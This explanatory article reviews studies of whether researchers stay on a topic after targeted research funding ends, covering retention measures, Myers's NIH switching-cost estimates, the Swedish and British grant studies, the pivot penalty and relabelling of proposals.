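# What happens to research topics when targeted funding ends

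## Targeted funding, how it ends, and what counts as staying on a topic

Targeted research funding is money that a funder sets aside for a topic it has chosen. For example, a government that wants more work on antibiotic resistance might announce the topic, invite proposals and pay for the best of them for a few years. Some writers call this thematic or mission-oriented funding. The funder usually hopes that researchers will keep working on the topic after the money stops, because by then they will have students, data and unfinished ideas. Only a few researchers have used data to study whether this happens.

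The main alternative to targeted funding is response-mode funding, also called open or investigator-initiated funding. Madsen and Nielsen, in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, distinguish the two by who proposes the aims, which is the funder in a targeted scheme and the researchers in a response-mode scheme. Both award money to projects by competition, unlike the block grants that governments pay to universities as a lump sum. Competitive funding has grown at the expense of block grants. In Denmark, its share of the national research budget rose from around 10 percent to almost 50 percent, according to Madsen (2021), in *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) describes the rise of targeted and mission-oriented funding as among the most significant trends in research policy of recent decades.

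The purest form of targeted funding is the request for applications (RFA), a one-time competition with its own budget. The term comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. NIH's *Types of Funding Opportunity Announcements (FOAs)* says an RFA covers a well-defined scientific area and gives the estimated sum set aside, the expected number of awards and the application deadline. *Find a Funding Opportunity*, a guide from NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), says applicants may choose their project but must keep to the topics in the notice.

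Funders also influence topics in less forceful ways. NIH issues program announcements, which stay open for up to three years and often have no dedicated money. NIH's *Understand Funding Opportunities* also describes a growing use of notices that direct applicants working on a certain topic to existing schemes. In Britain, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council lists priority areas and considers a proposal's fit with them as one factor in its assessment. Studies use "targeted" for funding that puts very different amounts of pressure on researchers, so a small effect may only mean that the pressure was weak.

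The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, an independent foundation set up in 1994, has good records of its RFAs. It publishes two or three calls a year on challenges in new areas of science and technology; one was titled "Software Intensive Systems". For each call, a panel discards the proposals that do not fit, outside reviewers assess the rest, and the panel decides which to fund. For *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) obtained the files of all 21 calls from 2011 to 2018. Across these calls, the foundation received 1,234 applications from 931 people, sent 611 out for review and funded 152, about one in eight.

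A title like "Software Intensive Systems" is so broad that many computer scientists could describe their existing work to fit it. Madsen makes the general point that broad priority areas make this easier. A researcher who does this will still be "on the topic" years later without ever having changed what they work on.

### How the money ends

Planned expiry is the simplest ending. The grant has an end date from the start, and everyone funded under the call loses the money at about the same time. In non-renewal, a grant holder whose term is over applies for another grant and is rejected, though a funder can also decline to repeat a whole call. When researchers compete for renewal, reviewers favor those they renew over those they reject, so some of the later difference between the two groups probably existed before the decision.

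Early termination stops a grant before its end date, so the holder has no time to finish papers or find other money, and a team may break up in the middle of an experiment. It is the harshest ending but also one of the more informative, because when a funder cancels a whole program, reviewers' opinions of individual researchers don't affect who loses funding.

When a budget stops growing, existing grants still run their course, but the people drawn in during the years of growth now compete for a sum that no longer expands. Budgets for a single topic can also fall after a peak. *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending* (Popp, 2015) shows that US government spending on wind energy research peaked after the energy crises of the 1970s and again in the mid-1990s. Because endings of this kind have no date, a study of individual grants could miss them altogether.

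Work can continue even after a planned end date. Funders often grant a no-cost extension, which gives researchers more time to finish the work but no more money. The term is listed in the glossary of the NIH BRAIN Initiative, a US brain research program. If a researcher takes an extra year, a count made four years after the official end comes only three years after the work stopped.

### The researcher, the institution and the topic

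People who ask whether a program "lasted" may mean that the researchers stayed interested in the topic, that the institution it paid for stayed open, or that anyone still works on the topic. Any of these can happen without the other two.

In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. The state of Utah paid for a National Cold Fusion Institute, which closed in 1991 after other laboratories had failed to reproduce the result. By then most physicists had dropped the subject, but a small circle kept working on it, including Fleischmann and Pons, who continued in France for years.

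The US charity now called March of Dimes began in 1938 as a foundation against polio. It helped fund the research behind the vaccines of the 1950s, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects. John Enders, who had used the charity's support to learn how to grow the polio virus in the laboratory, had already moved on to measles. The charity continued while polio research shrank, but that decline was not a failure, since the vaccines had removed most of the reason for studying polio.

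The Superconducting Super Collider is the opposite case, in which the topic continued although many of the project's physicists left the field. Congress cancelled this partly dug particle accelerator in Texas in 1993, and its laboratory closed. The search for the Higgs boson, one of the machine's main purposes, continued at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, which announced the discovery in 2012.

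Measuring whether researchers, institutions and topics continue after funding ends requires different data for each. One can track individual researchers through their publications, institutions through their budgets and staff lists, and a topic by counting all papers on it, including those by people who never received the original funding. A low figure at one level is weak evidence about the others. For example, even if every grant holder from a funding call left the topic, their work might still have produced a data set or method that attracted a younger group.

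### Measuring who stays

The simplest measure for researchers is the retention rate, the share of funded researchers who still publish on the targeted topic a set number of years after the funding ends. The analyst has to decide which papers count as on the topic, how many a researcher needs, and how long to wait. Unless the analyst sets a higher threshold, a researcher with one relevant paper in twenty counts the same as one who publishes only on the topic. The measure also counts researchers as having left the topic if they continue working on it at a company but stop publishing.

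Papers are still better evidence than grant texts, because applicants write proposals to please the funder. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, a 2023 comparison of EU and NIH programs, found that strategic funding had changed the descriptions of funded projects more than the content of the resulting papers.

A finer measure uses everything a researcher publishes. Madsen and Nielsen did this for 10,475 grants from two British research councils, 900 of them targeted. They sorted each holder's papers into three piles: those from before the grant, those that the holder reported as its output ("during"), and the other papers published after it had ended. To give every paper a topic they used a map of science from Leiden University, built from the citations among 20 million publications and divided into 868 topics. Each pile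 then becomes a list of 868 shares, most of them zero, and the similarity of two lists P and Q is the cosine of the angle between them:

S(P, Q) = Σ PᵢQᵢ / (√ΣPᵢ² · √ΣQᵢ²)

Pᵢ is topic i's share of the papers in the first pile, and Qᵢ is its share in the second. The score is 1 if the two piles have the same mix of topics and 0 if they have no topic in common.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has 80% of her papers on topic A and 20% on topic B before a call. During the grant, 40% are on A and 60% are on the targeted topic, T. Afterwards, 70% are on A, 10% on B and 20% on T. The similarity between before and during is 0.54, and between before and after it is 0.96. By this measure, she shows nearly complete reversion, meaning a return towards the topics she studied before the grant. But because a fifth of her papers are still on T, she would also count as retained in a headcount. Both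 descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them in a study's abstract could be misled.

High before-and-after similarity is also ambiguous because it can come from a newcomer (a funded researcher who had not worked on the topic before the call) returning to old subjects, or from an incumbent, who had worked on it before, carrying on. The funder would regard the first as a loss and the second as a success of sorts. Distinguishing them requires measuring the share of papers on the targeted topic itself, or something close to it. Mancuso and Broström did this by comparing the wording of each researcher's titles and abstracts with the text of the call, year by year, from five years before it to five years after.

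The scores also depend on how finely the map divides science. When Madsen and Nielsen replaced their 868 topics with 3,972 narrower ones, the average before-and-during similarity for response-mode grants fell from 0.66 to 0.58, even though the people and papers were the same. Scores are therefore comparable within a study, but hardly between studies.

The main sample includes only researchers with at least two papers in each of the three periods. That is sensible, since one cannot compute a mix of topics without papers, but it excludes anyone who stopped publishing when the money ended. The scores therefore cover only the topics of researchers who kept publishing, and a program could score well even if half its people left research.

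### What would have happened without the call

Scientists often change topics without a funder asking them to. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied the 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers in the American Physical Society's journals. They linked two papers by the same physicist if they shared at least one reference, then used an algorithm to group the linked papers into clusters. They counted each cluster of more than two papers as a major topic. The typical physicist had about four major topics over a career, or three if a major topic had to include more than five papers. For half of the physicists, the three largest topics contained over 70% of their papers.

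The chance that a physicist's next paper is on a different topic from the last rises early in their career, peaks around year 20 and then declines. This chance has also risen over the decades, although the number of topics per person has hardly changed. Recent physicists keep several topics going at once, whereas earlier ones tended to finish one before starting another.

That pattern affects how any follow-up study should be read, because someone who wins a grant 15 years into a career and holds it for five would be close to the peak of ordinary switching when the grant ends. Going back to old topics is ordinary too. Zeng and colleagues could reproduce the observed number of topics per year with a simple model in which a scientist has a 60% chance of starting the next paper from a randomly chosen earlier one, and otherwise continues from the latest. So physicists would return to old topics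 to some extent even without a targeted grant ending. The main data cover only prolific physicists, though the results were similar for physicists with 20 or more papers and in a second data set from computer science.

The other complication is the selection effect, a difference between funded and unfunded researchers that existed before the funding. Funders pick people with strong records, often in the topic of the call. Those people would have published more on it than unfunded researchers even without the money.

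The usual remedy is to compare grant holders with matched controls, unfunded or differently funded researchers who resembled them beforehand. The choice of controls affects what the comparison shows. Madsen and Nielsen compared targeted with response-mode grant holders, matched on citations, number of papers, career length, main discipline, size of grant, type of grant and research council. About half of the grants, 5,184, remained after matching. They point out that without an unfunded group they cannot say how grant holders differ from the ordinary scientist. They also did not match on how close a person's earlier work was to the funder's priority, which separates incumbents from newcomers.

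Mancuso and Broström did match on that. For every Swedish call, they assembled the researchers who could plausibly have applied, a median of 6,123 per call, and chose controls with similar seniority, gender, publication record and closeness to the call in each of the five years before it. They then used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the control group from the change in the funded group over the same years and treating the remainder as the effect. This method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the call. Their tests found no sign that the groups had been diverging beforehand, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

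They also had data on rejected applicants, which let them separate two effects of a call. The application effect comes from preparing a proposal, which makes people read, find partners and think up projects, and may shift their research even if they lose. The funding effect comes from receiving the money. A study that compares winners with losers measures only the funding effect. Since losers in the Swedish calls moved towards the topic about as far as winners did, such a study can miss most of a call's effect.

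### Late papers

Research takes years to reach print, so papers continue to appear after the funding ends. To estimate how long this lasts in energy research, Popp compared government budgets for biofuels, energy efficiency, solar and wind with the number of journal articles from each country between the early 1990s and 2011, controlling for factors such as energy policy and fuel prices. An extra million dollars led to one or two more publications in most of these fields, but just under 0.2 in energy efficiency, with lags of up to ten years between the first funding and the paper. For wind, most of the extra papers came within three years and the total levelled off after seven. The total for solar levelled off after six. For biofuels, the effects were still strong in years nine and ten. Crespi and Geuna, whose 2008 study of university research in 14 countries Popp cites, had put the best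 lag at six to seven years.

If a grant lasts three years, a paper published ten years after the first payment appears seven years after the last one. Anyone counting publications at that point would record the researcher as having stayed on the topic, even though the paper may only report the last of the data collected under the grant.

Popp worked with national totals, so his figures do not show that any single grant takes ten years to produce results. The effects that appear years later in those totals could come from slow projects or from people and laboratories that the money brought into the field permanently. He raises the second possibility for biofuels, but his data cannot settle it. This uncertainty is a problem because only the second explanation would be the persistence that funders hope for, rather than a delay.

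A partial fix is to sort papers by whether they came from the grant rather than by date. In the British study, any paper that a grant holder had reported as an output of the grant counted as "during", however late it appeared. This works only to the extent that grant holders report all their papers. A late paper that goes unreported counts as "after" and makes the researcher look more committed to the topic than they are.

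### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a funder runs a call on a new topic and funds 100 researchers, 60 incumbents and 40 newcomers. Four years after the money ends, an analyst checks who still publishes on the topic, and does the same for 100 matched controls who never applied.

| | Funded researchers still on the topic | Matched controls on the topic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
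| Incumbents (60) | 55 (92%) | 50 (83%) | 5 |
| Newcomers (40) | 10 (25%) | 4 (10%) | 6 |
| All (100) | 65 (65%) | 54 (54%) | 11 |

The raw retention rate is 65%, and a funder could accurately report that figure. But 54 of the controls are also on the topic, so if the matching is good, the call accounts for 11 of the 65. Most of the rest are incumbents who would have worked on the topic anyway. Among newcomers, whom the call was presumably meant to attract, retention is 25%.

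Even the estimate of 11 is uncertain. The groups are small, and a rough 95% interval that treats them as independent samples runs from about 1 to 21. Publication lag could lower the estimate further. If three of the ten remaining newcomers are only writing up the last results of the old grant, newcomer retention drops to 17.5% and the call accounts for 8. The choice of controls matters just as much. Some rejected applicants took up the topic while writing their proposals, so using rejected applicants as controls would probably have produced a smaller difference, and that difference would have measured the effect of the money alone.

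Suppose the funder had spent everything on one group. At the same rates, 92 of 100 incumbents would stay on the topic, about 8 of them because of the call. Of 100 newcomers, only 25 would stay, but 15 of them would do so because of the call. A funder that judged by raw retention would always pick incumbents. Incumbents are also easier to recruit, because newcomers face switching costs, which are the money, time, equipment and expertise that a researcher gives up by moving to a different topic.

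## How much it takes to move a researcher to a new topic

The best-known estimate of these switching costs comes from Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), he looked at which scientists applied to NIH's RFAs. If scientists apply mainly to RFAs close to their past work, even when more distant ones offer far more money, changing topic must be costly to them. The extra money needed to offset a given distance from their past work measures that cost.

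### Putting a price on distance

Myers needed a number for how far each call was from each scientist's earlier work. He used the algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine runs to find related articles in PubMed, its database of biomedical papers. It scores two documents, a and b, by the topics they share:

Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ w(j, a) · w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) · √(1/f(j))

Here f(j) is how often topic j occurs in the whole literature, and λ(j, x) depends on how many times the topic occurs in document x. Two documents get a high score if both mention the same rare topics many times.

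Myers then paired potential applicants with calls, which gave 20.2 million pairs, and noted for each pair whether the scientist applied. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. He modelled the decision of scientist i about call j as

Entry(i, j) = F(s) + G(p) + δ·n + γ·X + error

where s is the similarity between the scientist's past work and the call, p is the money set aside, n is the number of competitors the scientist expects, and X stands for other features of the call, such as its year and the NIH institute behind it. F and G describe how much similarity and money change the chance of applying.

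The model includes expected competitors because a call offering more money attracts more applicants, which lowers each one's chance of winning. Nobody records how many competitors a scientist expects, so Myers estimated the number. He predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the other variables, then added up the predictions for everyone except the scientist in question. In one version of the model, one standard deviation more money brought 2.4 extra applications per 10,000 pairs when he ignored competitors and 4.1 when he accounted for them. One standard deviation more similarity brought 16 to 18, at least four times the effect of money.

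Being in the top percentile of similarity to a call's topic has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). So a call draws mostly on a small group of people who already work close to its topic.

To estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic, Myers compared how funding and distance from the scientist's past work affect the chance of applying. Suppose that an extra $1 million raises that chance by 2 in 10,000, and that moving the call one step farther from the scientist's past work lowers it by 6 in 10,000. Offsetting that step would then take $3 million. In the real data, a scientist was indifferent between a project of average distance and one that was one standard deviation closer if the more distant project came with four times the expected funding.

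One standard deviation is a small change. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A relatively close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, and one at an average distance would be work on a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Most outsiders would call all three the same kind of research.

Myers has stated the cost in several ways. The abstract of the published article says only that a small change requires a substantial amount of expected funding, and the fourfold figure appears in the appendix. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the same fourfold increase for one standard deviation and puts it at an extra $1 million per year. The two figures roughly agree, since the average award in Myers's data paid about $400,000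 in its first year, and quadrupling that adds $1.2 million.

The other figure, about $4 million, comes from a 2019 essay that Myers wrote for a London School of Economics blog. A scientist would have to expect that much before taking on a project that differs by 30% from their earlier work. The figure is a sum rather than an increase, and it refers to a percentage change rather than a standard deviation, so converting it into the other figures requires knowing how widely the scores vary. For comparison, NIH set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each of these calls. Changes of 30% are nevertheless common in the data, presumably because some scientists find moving easier than others do or have their own reasons to move.

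All these figures measure what it takes to make a researcher apply, not just what a laboratory would spend on the move. They reflect the price of equipment, which in biomedicine is often more than $100,000 for a single piece, but also lost expertise, attachment to a subject and the influence of colleagues. Myers's data do not separate these factors, and the distinction matters for whether researchers stay on the new topic.

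The estimate would be too high if NIH put more money behind topics that scientists dislike, because large sums would then seem to attract few researchers. This is plausible, because NIH staff told Myers that they use RFAs to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. But Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, and Hegde and Sampat, whom Myers cites, found that the lobbying behind those requests tends to follow scientific opportunity, so the resulting RFAs may be more attractive than average.

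Myers also compared the size of awards. If researchers have to change topics to win an RFA, RFA awards should be larger than those from open competitions. First-year RFA awards were about 9% larger than open awards in the same research area and period, and about 22% larger when he compared awards to the same scientist. This premium is small, but researchers might still need much more money to make a big change of topic, if those who apply for RFAs hardly have to change theirs. Myers also found that RFAs attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the additional cost of getting researchers to move.

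### Applying and winning

Myers's model is about who applies. The Swedish study, which Mancuso and Broström published in 2026 as *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, is about what applicants do next. In the earlier working paper, Mancuso and Broström report that applicants' papers moved towards the topic of the call by 12.3% of a standard deviation more than those of matched non-applicants over the following five years. For losing applicants alone, the figure was 11.6%. Winners did not differ significantly from matched losers, and the estimate was slightly negative, at −1.6%. (The Swedish scores come from a different algorithm, so one cannot price this shift at an eighth of Myers's figure.)

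Mancuso and Broström interpret the losing applicants' movement as an effect of applying. They suggest that these applicants may find other money for the project or carry out a smaller version without extra money. They cite an earlier study of Sinergia, a Swiss program for interdisciplinary projects, in which Ayoubi and colleagues found that applicants published more than comparable non-applicants, whether or not they won.

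If this interpretation is right, most of the researchers who change topics in response to a call never receive money from the funder. In the Swedish calls, 88% of applications were unsuccessful, so if successful and unsuccessful applicants shifted equally, the unsuccessful ones accounted for about 88% of the total shift.

But selection could produce the same pattern. A materials scientist might have started working on batteries, with a student on the project, but not yet published anything about them. When a call on energy materials appears, she applies because the work fits. Her battery papers come out over the next three years whether or not she wins, but in the data it looks as if applying led her to change topic. Neither matching on published papers nor checking that the groups were on parallel paths beforehand can remove this problem, because her publications had not yet started to change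 when she applied.

Mancuso and Broström discuss this possibility and expect it to be limited in RFAs, because applicants to open competitions have more freedom to propose what they are already doing. But they say in the 2026 article that they have not definitively separated the effect of the call from selection. Interviews with scientists suggest that the problem could be serious. In *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, several successful applicants said that reviewers expected so much pilot data that they had done much of the research before applying.

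Two other results fit either explanation. The gap between applicants and non-applicants stopped growing about three years after the call, which could mean that applicants were publishing work already underway, or that they had a burst of new ideas and then moved on. The shift was somewhat larger among applicants whose proposals survived the first screening, who may have put more effort into the application or been further along with the work. A funder could settle the question by personally inviting a random half of the eligible scientists to apply and comparing the later papers of the two halves.

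The Swedish study's finding that funding had no effect is also uncertain, because a sample of only 152 winners could have been too small to detect a modest one. At NIH, Myers found that winners' papers moved closer to the call than losers' papers, although the difference faded within four to five years. His comparison was probably the stronger of the two, because he used proposals of equal quality whose chances of funding differed only because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The fields also differed. Only two of the Swedish calls were in medicine, and a losing applicant in computing or mathematics may find it easier to go ahead without the grant than one who needs laboratory animals.

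There was weak evidence that junior winners, especially men, even moved away from the topic compared with unsuccessful applicants. Mancuso and Broström suggest this may be because the panels favored projects that were already underway, so the winners were soon ready for something else.

### The pivot penalty

Researchers who do move also tend to receive fewer citations. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals in its reference list with those cited in the author's previous papers. It used the same kind of cosine score that Madsen and Nielsen applied to topics. A biologist who suddenly cites mostly economics journals would have made a large pivot.

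Hill and colleagues' main analysis covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015, according to Nature Asia (2025). The larger the pivot, the fewer citations the paper received and the less likely it was to be in the top 5% by citations. The results of large pivots were also harder to publish. Patents showed a similar pattern, and Hill and colleagues found the penalty across fields, career stages and funding contexts.

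Researchers may change topic because their old work was going badly, in which case their later papers would have done poorly anyway. The Covid-19 pandemic helps test this explanation because it drew in many scientists who had no such reason to move. Covid papers did well in general because demand for them was high. Even so, *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that papers by researchers who switched to the topic had a 61% lower hit rate than similar papers from the period that involved no pivot. These researchers still chose to switch, but a tendency for weaker scientists to move probably does not explain the whole gap.

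Studies of whole careers are less discouraging about changing topics. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) found that citations rose when researchers changed subject from one three-year window to the next, according to the review of earlier work in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*. However, the same study also associates a one standard deviation increase in specialization with 25.7% more citations per paper. Zeng and colleagues found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later on. These are correlations, and successful senior scientists may be freer to switch. The findings are compatible with a pivot penalty if it falls mainly on the first papers after a move, and researchers who then concentrate on the new topic recover.

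Lost expertise and contacts cannot explain the whole penalty, because people with little of either to lose also face it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who applied to PhD programs outside their own discipline were at a disadvantage in admissions. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the target discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage. The admissions committees' doubts had some basis, since pivoters who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Still, the effect of the letters suggests that a funder could make a new topic easier to enter by pairing newcomers with established people in it, which might cost far less than quadrupling the grant.

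### Relabelling

An applicant can avoid most of these difficulties by relabelling, or using the call's vocabulary to describe work they had already planned, as many computer scientists could have done for "Software Intensive Systems". In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* (2024), researchers from several countries described tailoring their topics to what they thought funders wanted. Some also mentioned writing large proposals and using a small part of the money for the research that really interested them. British scientists had described similar "game-playing" in *Basic Blue Skies Research in the UK* (2008). These accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

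Comparing project descriptions with the resulting papers is one way to look for relabelling on a larger scale. In *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023) did this for 26,510 projects funded by the EU and NIH. They trained a program to sort texts into basic biomedical research, treatment, diagnosis and screening, risk factors in the population, and health management and policy. The EU funds collaborative health projects through strategic calls, which it redesigns about every seven years. The descriptions of these projects shifted strongly towards population health, diagnosis and health systems. The European Research Council, an EU funder that lets researchers choose their topics, and two long-standing NIH schemes showed much less change. But the papers from the EU's collaborative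 projects shifted only moderately, and basic biomedical research remained a central part of them.

Relabelling would produce this gap, but so could other causes. Laboratory work may generate more papers per project than work on health policy, whose results often appear in reports and guidelines. Projects also change for honest reasons. Coburn, in *Why researchers change direction*, interviewed 21 biomedical scientists and found that projects often changed between the grant and the publication because of failed experiments, chance findings, new collaborators and, in some cases, an institution moving its malaria researchers to Covid. The EU comparison also covers portfolios rather than people, so it can't show what any applicant would have done without the call.

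The texts of funding notices and the papers a funder supports sometimes change in the same direction. *A thirty-year trend of increasing clinical orientation at the National Institutes of Health* (2025) reports that both NIH's targeted funding notices and the papers it supported became more clinical over the decades. However, the papers had already started becoming more clinical in the late 1980s, and electronic texts of the notices only go back to 1995, so the research may have influenced the notices as much as they influenced it.

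Myers's results show that relabelling has limits. If any scientist could describe any project so that it fit a call, distance from the topic would hardly affect who applied. In the NIH data, distance affected who applied more than anything else did. Relabelling probably works well for people who are already near the topic and badly for everyone else. This is still a problem for funders, because the people near the topic are also the most likely to apply.

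Rewording old projects to fit a funding call also makes topic change harder to measure. The Swedish similarity scores use the words in titles and abstracts. An applicant who has rewritten an old project as work on "smart systems" may keep the phrase in the resulting papers, whether or not they get the grant, and the score will rise even though the research is the same. Some of the 12% shift could come from this rewording. Measures that use citations or the journals a paper cites should be harder to influence by changing a few words.

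### Whether costly entry means easy exit

Myers estimates that it takes a fourfold increase in funding to bring researchers to a new topic. Part of that increase makes up for the one-time effort of switching, which they don't have to repeat in order to stay. So the estimate doesn't imply that they will leave as soon as the extra funding ends.

Let A be the value to a researcher of continuing with her old topic, T the value of working on the new topic without a targeted grant, and C the cost of moving. She takes up the new topic if the grant is worth at least

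G = (A − T) + C

When the grant ends, the researcher has already spent C, the cost of moving to the new topic. If going back costs R, she stays as long as A − T is no larger than R. C no longer affects her decision directly, but it may indirectly, because a move that is expensive in one direction is often expensive in the other.

Two hypothetical researchers need grants of the same size to move to a new topic. For both, moving back costs half as much as the original move.

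| | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the old topic (A) | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the new topic without the grant (T) | 90 | 60 |
| Cost of moving (C) | 40 | 10 |
| Smallest grant that makes her move (G) | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of going back (R) | 20 | 5 |
| Advantage of the old topic after the grant (A − T) | 10 | 40 |
| Outcome | Stays | Goes back |

Researcher 1 likes the new topic almost as much as the old one but needs a new laboratory for it. Once she has the laboratory, returning to the old topic would gain her 10 and cost her 20, so she stays. Researcher 2 could move easily but prefers the old topic, so she leaves the new one when the funding ends. Myers's estimate corresponds to G, which is the same for both researchers, so it cannot be used to predict which of them will stay.

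The size of R therefore matters a lot, and for many researchers it is probably small. According to *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, a professor's skill and standing in heart transplantation do not shrink because she also publishes on other things. After three or four years on a targeted grant, a newcomer to a topic still has 15 years of knowledge of her old one, along with colleagues who know her name. Her first papers on the new topic count as pivots and incur the pivot penalty, but a paper on the old topic cites journals she has cited many times, so going back carries little or no penalty.

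When the grant ends, a researcher may also lose part of what she gained by moving to the new topic. Equipment usually stays in the laboratory, but a postdoc she hired for expertise in the topic leaves when the salary runs out. If she never learned the postdoc's methods herself, she loses that expertise and has less reason to stay with the topic.

T can grow during the grant. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* (2012) proposes that scientists enter a niche hoping to gain reputation and leave if that doesn't happen. If it does, more people want to collaborate with them on that subject, and the work can become self-sustaining. Meanwhile, work on the researcher's old topic may have advanced without her. The paper offers a theory rather than a finding, but it implies that newcomers whose early papers do well should be much more likely to stay than those whose papers go unnoticed.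 Because of the pivot penalty, many newcomers' early papers will go unnoticed.

T also depends on whether anyone else funds the topic. Once her targeted grant ends, a newcomer must compete for response-mode funding against people who have worked on the topic for much longer. She may be able to compete if the topic has become a normal part of her field. If the closed call was the only source of money, T may be close to zero, and even someone with a new laboratory and a high cost of return will have to leave.

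Researchers who relabelled their existing work to fit the funded topic barely had to change what they studied, so their staying doesn't show whether newcomers will stay. Myers found that NIH winners' shift toward the funded topic faded, which suggests that the pull of their earlier work was often stronger than any attachment to the new topic that the grant had created.

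## What grant holders study after a targeted grant expires

Myers's finding that the effect faded at NIH has contributed to a wider view that targeted funding changes researchers' topics only temporarily. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* cites his study for this view, along with those by Madsen and Nielsen and by Mancuso and Broström. The three studies do not support it equally well. In the Swedish data, the gap between applicants and non-applicants stopped growing after about three years, which does not mean it closed. At NIH, the gap between winners and losers faded, but Myers counted the years from the award decision, when the winners' money was only beginning to arrive.

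Two studies from 2026 add other countries and fields. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* covers grants from Norway and Switzerland. (RoRI is the Research on Research Institute, based in London.) Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, looked at clean energy in the United States. The studies differ in almost every choice an analyst can make:

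| Study | Sample | Compared with | Measure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | 4,949 applications to NIH RFAs | Losing applicants with equally good proposals | Similarity of papers to the call | Five years from the award decision |
| Madsen and Nielsen | 10,475 British grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience | Holders of response-mode grants | Similarity between a researcher's own topics before, during and after | Continues past the end of the grant |
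| RoRI | Grants from the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation | Holders of non-targeted grants | Change in topics across all of a researcher's papers | Before, during and after the grant |
| Popp and colleagues | Grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) | Matched controls | Similarity of papers to the topic of the grant | Before and after funding |

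### Five years at NIH

Myers could compare winners with equally good losers because a middling proposal's success can depend on the budget of the NIH institute that covers the disease. Reviewers score a proposal against others in the same area of science, but it then competes for that institute's budget. In Myers's sample, 47% of RFA applications won, and one standard deviation of bad luck with budgets lowered an application's chance of winning by 17 to 21 percentage points.

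He then estimated the effect of winning separately for each of the five years after the decision. Winners published more than equally good losers, and their papers were closer in topic to the call. Both differences faded after four to five years. The American Council on Science and Health, summarizing an early draft of the study, put the increase in publications at 16% to 24%. That is roughly two extra papers, since the average RFA applicant published about ten papers as first or last author after the decision.

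A modest increase in output, combined with a temporary shift in topic, suggests that many winners added work on the call's topic without giving up older projects. Suppose a researcher would normally write ten papers on her usual subjects, and the grant pays for two more on the topic of the call. That topic now makes up a sixth of her output. When the grant ends, the two extra papers stop and the other ten continue. In the data, her work moves towards the call's topic and back again, although she never dropped any of her usual work. Some winners surely did give up older projects to make room.

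Myers's data end at about the same time as the average grant. They show that winners were hardly closer to the call than losers by then, but they cover very little of what winners did without the money. ACSH gives the typical length of an RFA grant as four years, and the amounts in Myers's appendix suggest something similar. Awards in his data averaged about $400,000 in the first year and $1.9 million in total, enough for four to five years at the first-year rate.

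It is odd that the difference faded so early. Papers from the last years of the grants should still have been coming out. Perhaps winners published the most relevant results first and let the later work wander. It is also possible that the losers caught up. NIH allowed a losing RFA applicant to revise the proposal and send it to an open competition, and its records do not link the two applications. The gap would close either way, as in this hypothetical example of average similarity to a call:

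| | Before the call | Year 2 | Year 5, if winners go back | Year 5, if losers catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 20 | 30 | 22 | 30 |
| Losers | 20 | 22 | 22 | 30 |
| Gap | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the call has shifted the research of everyone who applied, and nobody has gone back. This would be a good result for the funder, but comparing winners with losers would make the effect appear to have faded. The scenario is more plausible than it may seem, because the Swedish losers moved about as far as the winners. To distinguish it from a case where the effect really did fade, an analyst would need to track each group over time, ideally alongside a third group that never applied.

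Myers's winners, however, could apply for continued funding when their first term ended, and those who got it had a good reason to stay on the topic. Myers could not separately study the winners whose funding stopped, and among them the effect might have faded faster.

Myers concludes that a persistent change may take much larger sums. The draft that ACSH quotes says the investments would also have to be "sustained". This is a plausible guess, given how much money it takes to get scientists to apply for grants on distant topics. But the fading of the effect shows only that grants of the usual size did not keep winners ahead of losers. A bigger grant might make the effect last longer, or it might just produce more papers before the same return to old topics.

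### Side projects that look like changes of direction

The British study is better suited to showing what happens after a grant expires because it treats papers published after the end date separately. Madsen and Nielsen, who first presented the work in Madsen's thesis, found that holders of targeted grants changed their topics slightly more than similar researchers with response-mode grants. After the funding ended, both groups tended to move back towards their original interests.

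The response-mode group had chosen their own projects, so their return to earlier topics must have causes other than leaving a topic chosen by a funder. One is the ordinary habit of going back to old subjects, which Zeng and colleagues found among physicists. Another is probably how the study groups papers. The "during" papers are only those the researcher reported as output of one grant, while the "before" papers come from everything she was working on at the time.

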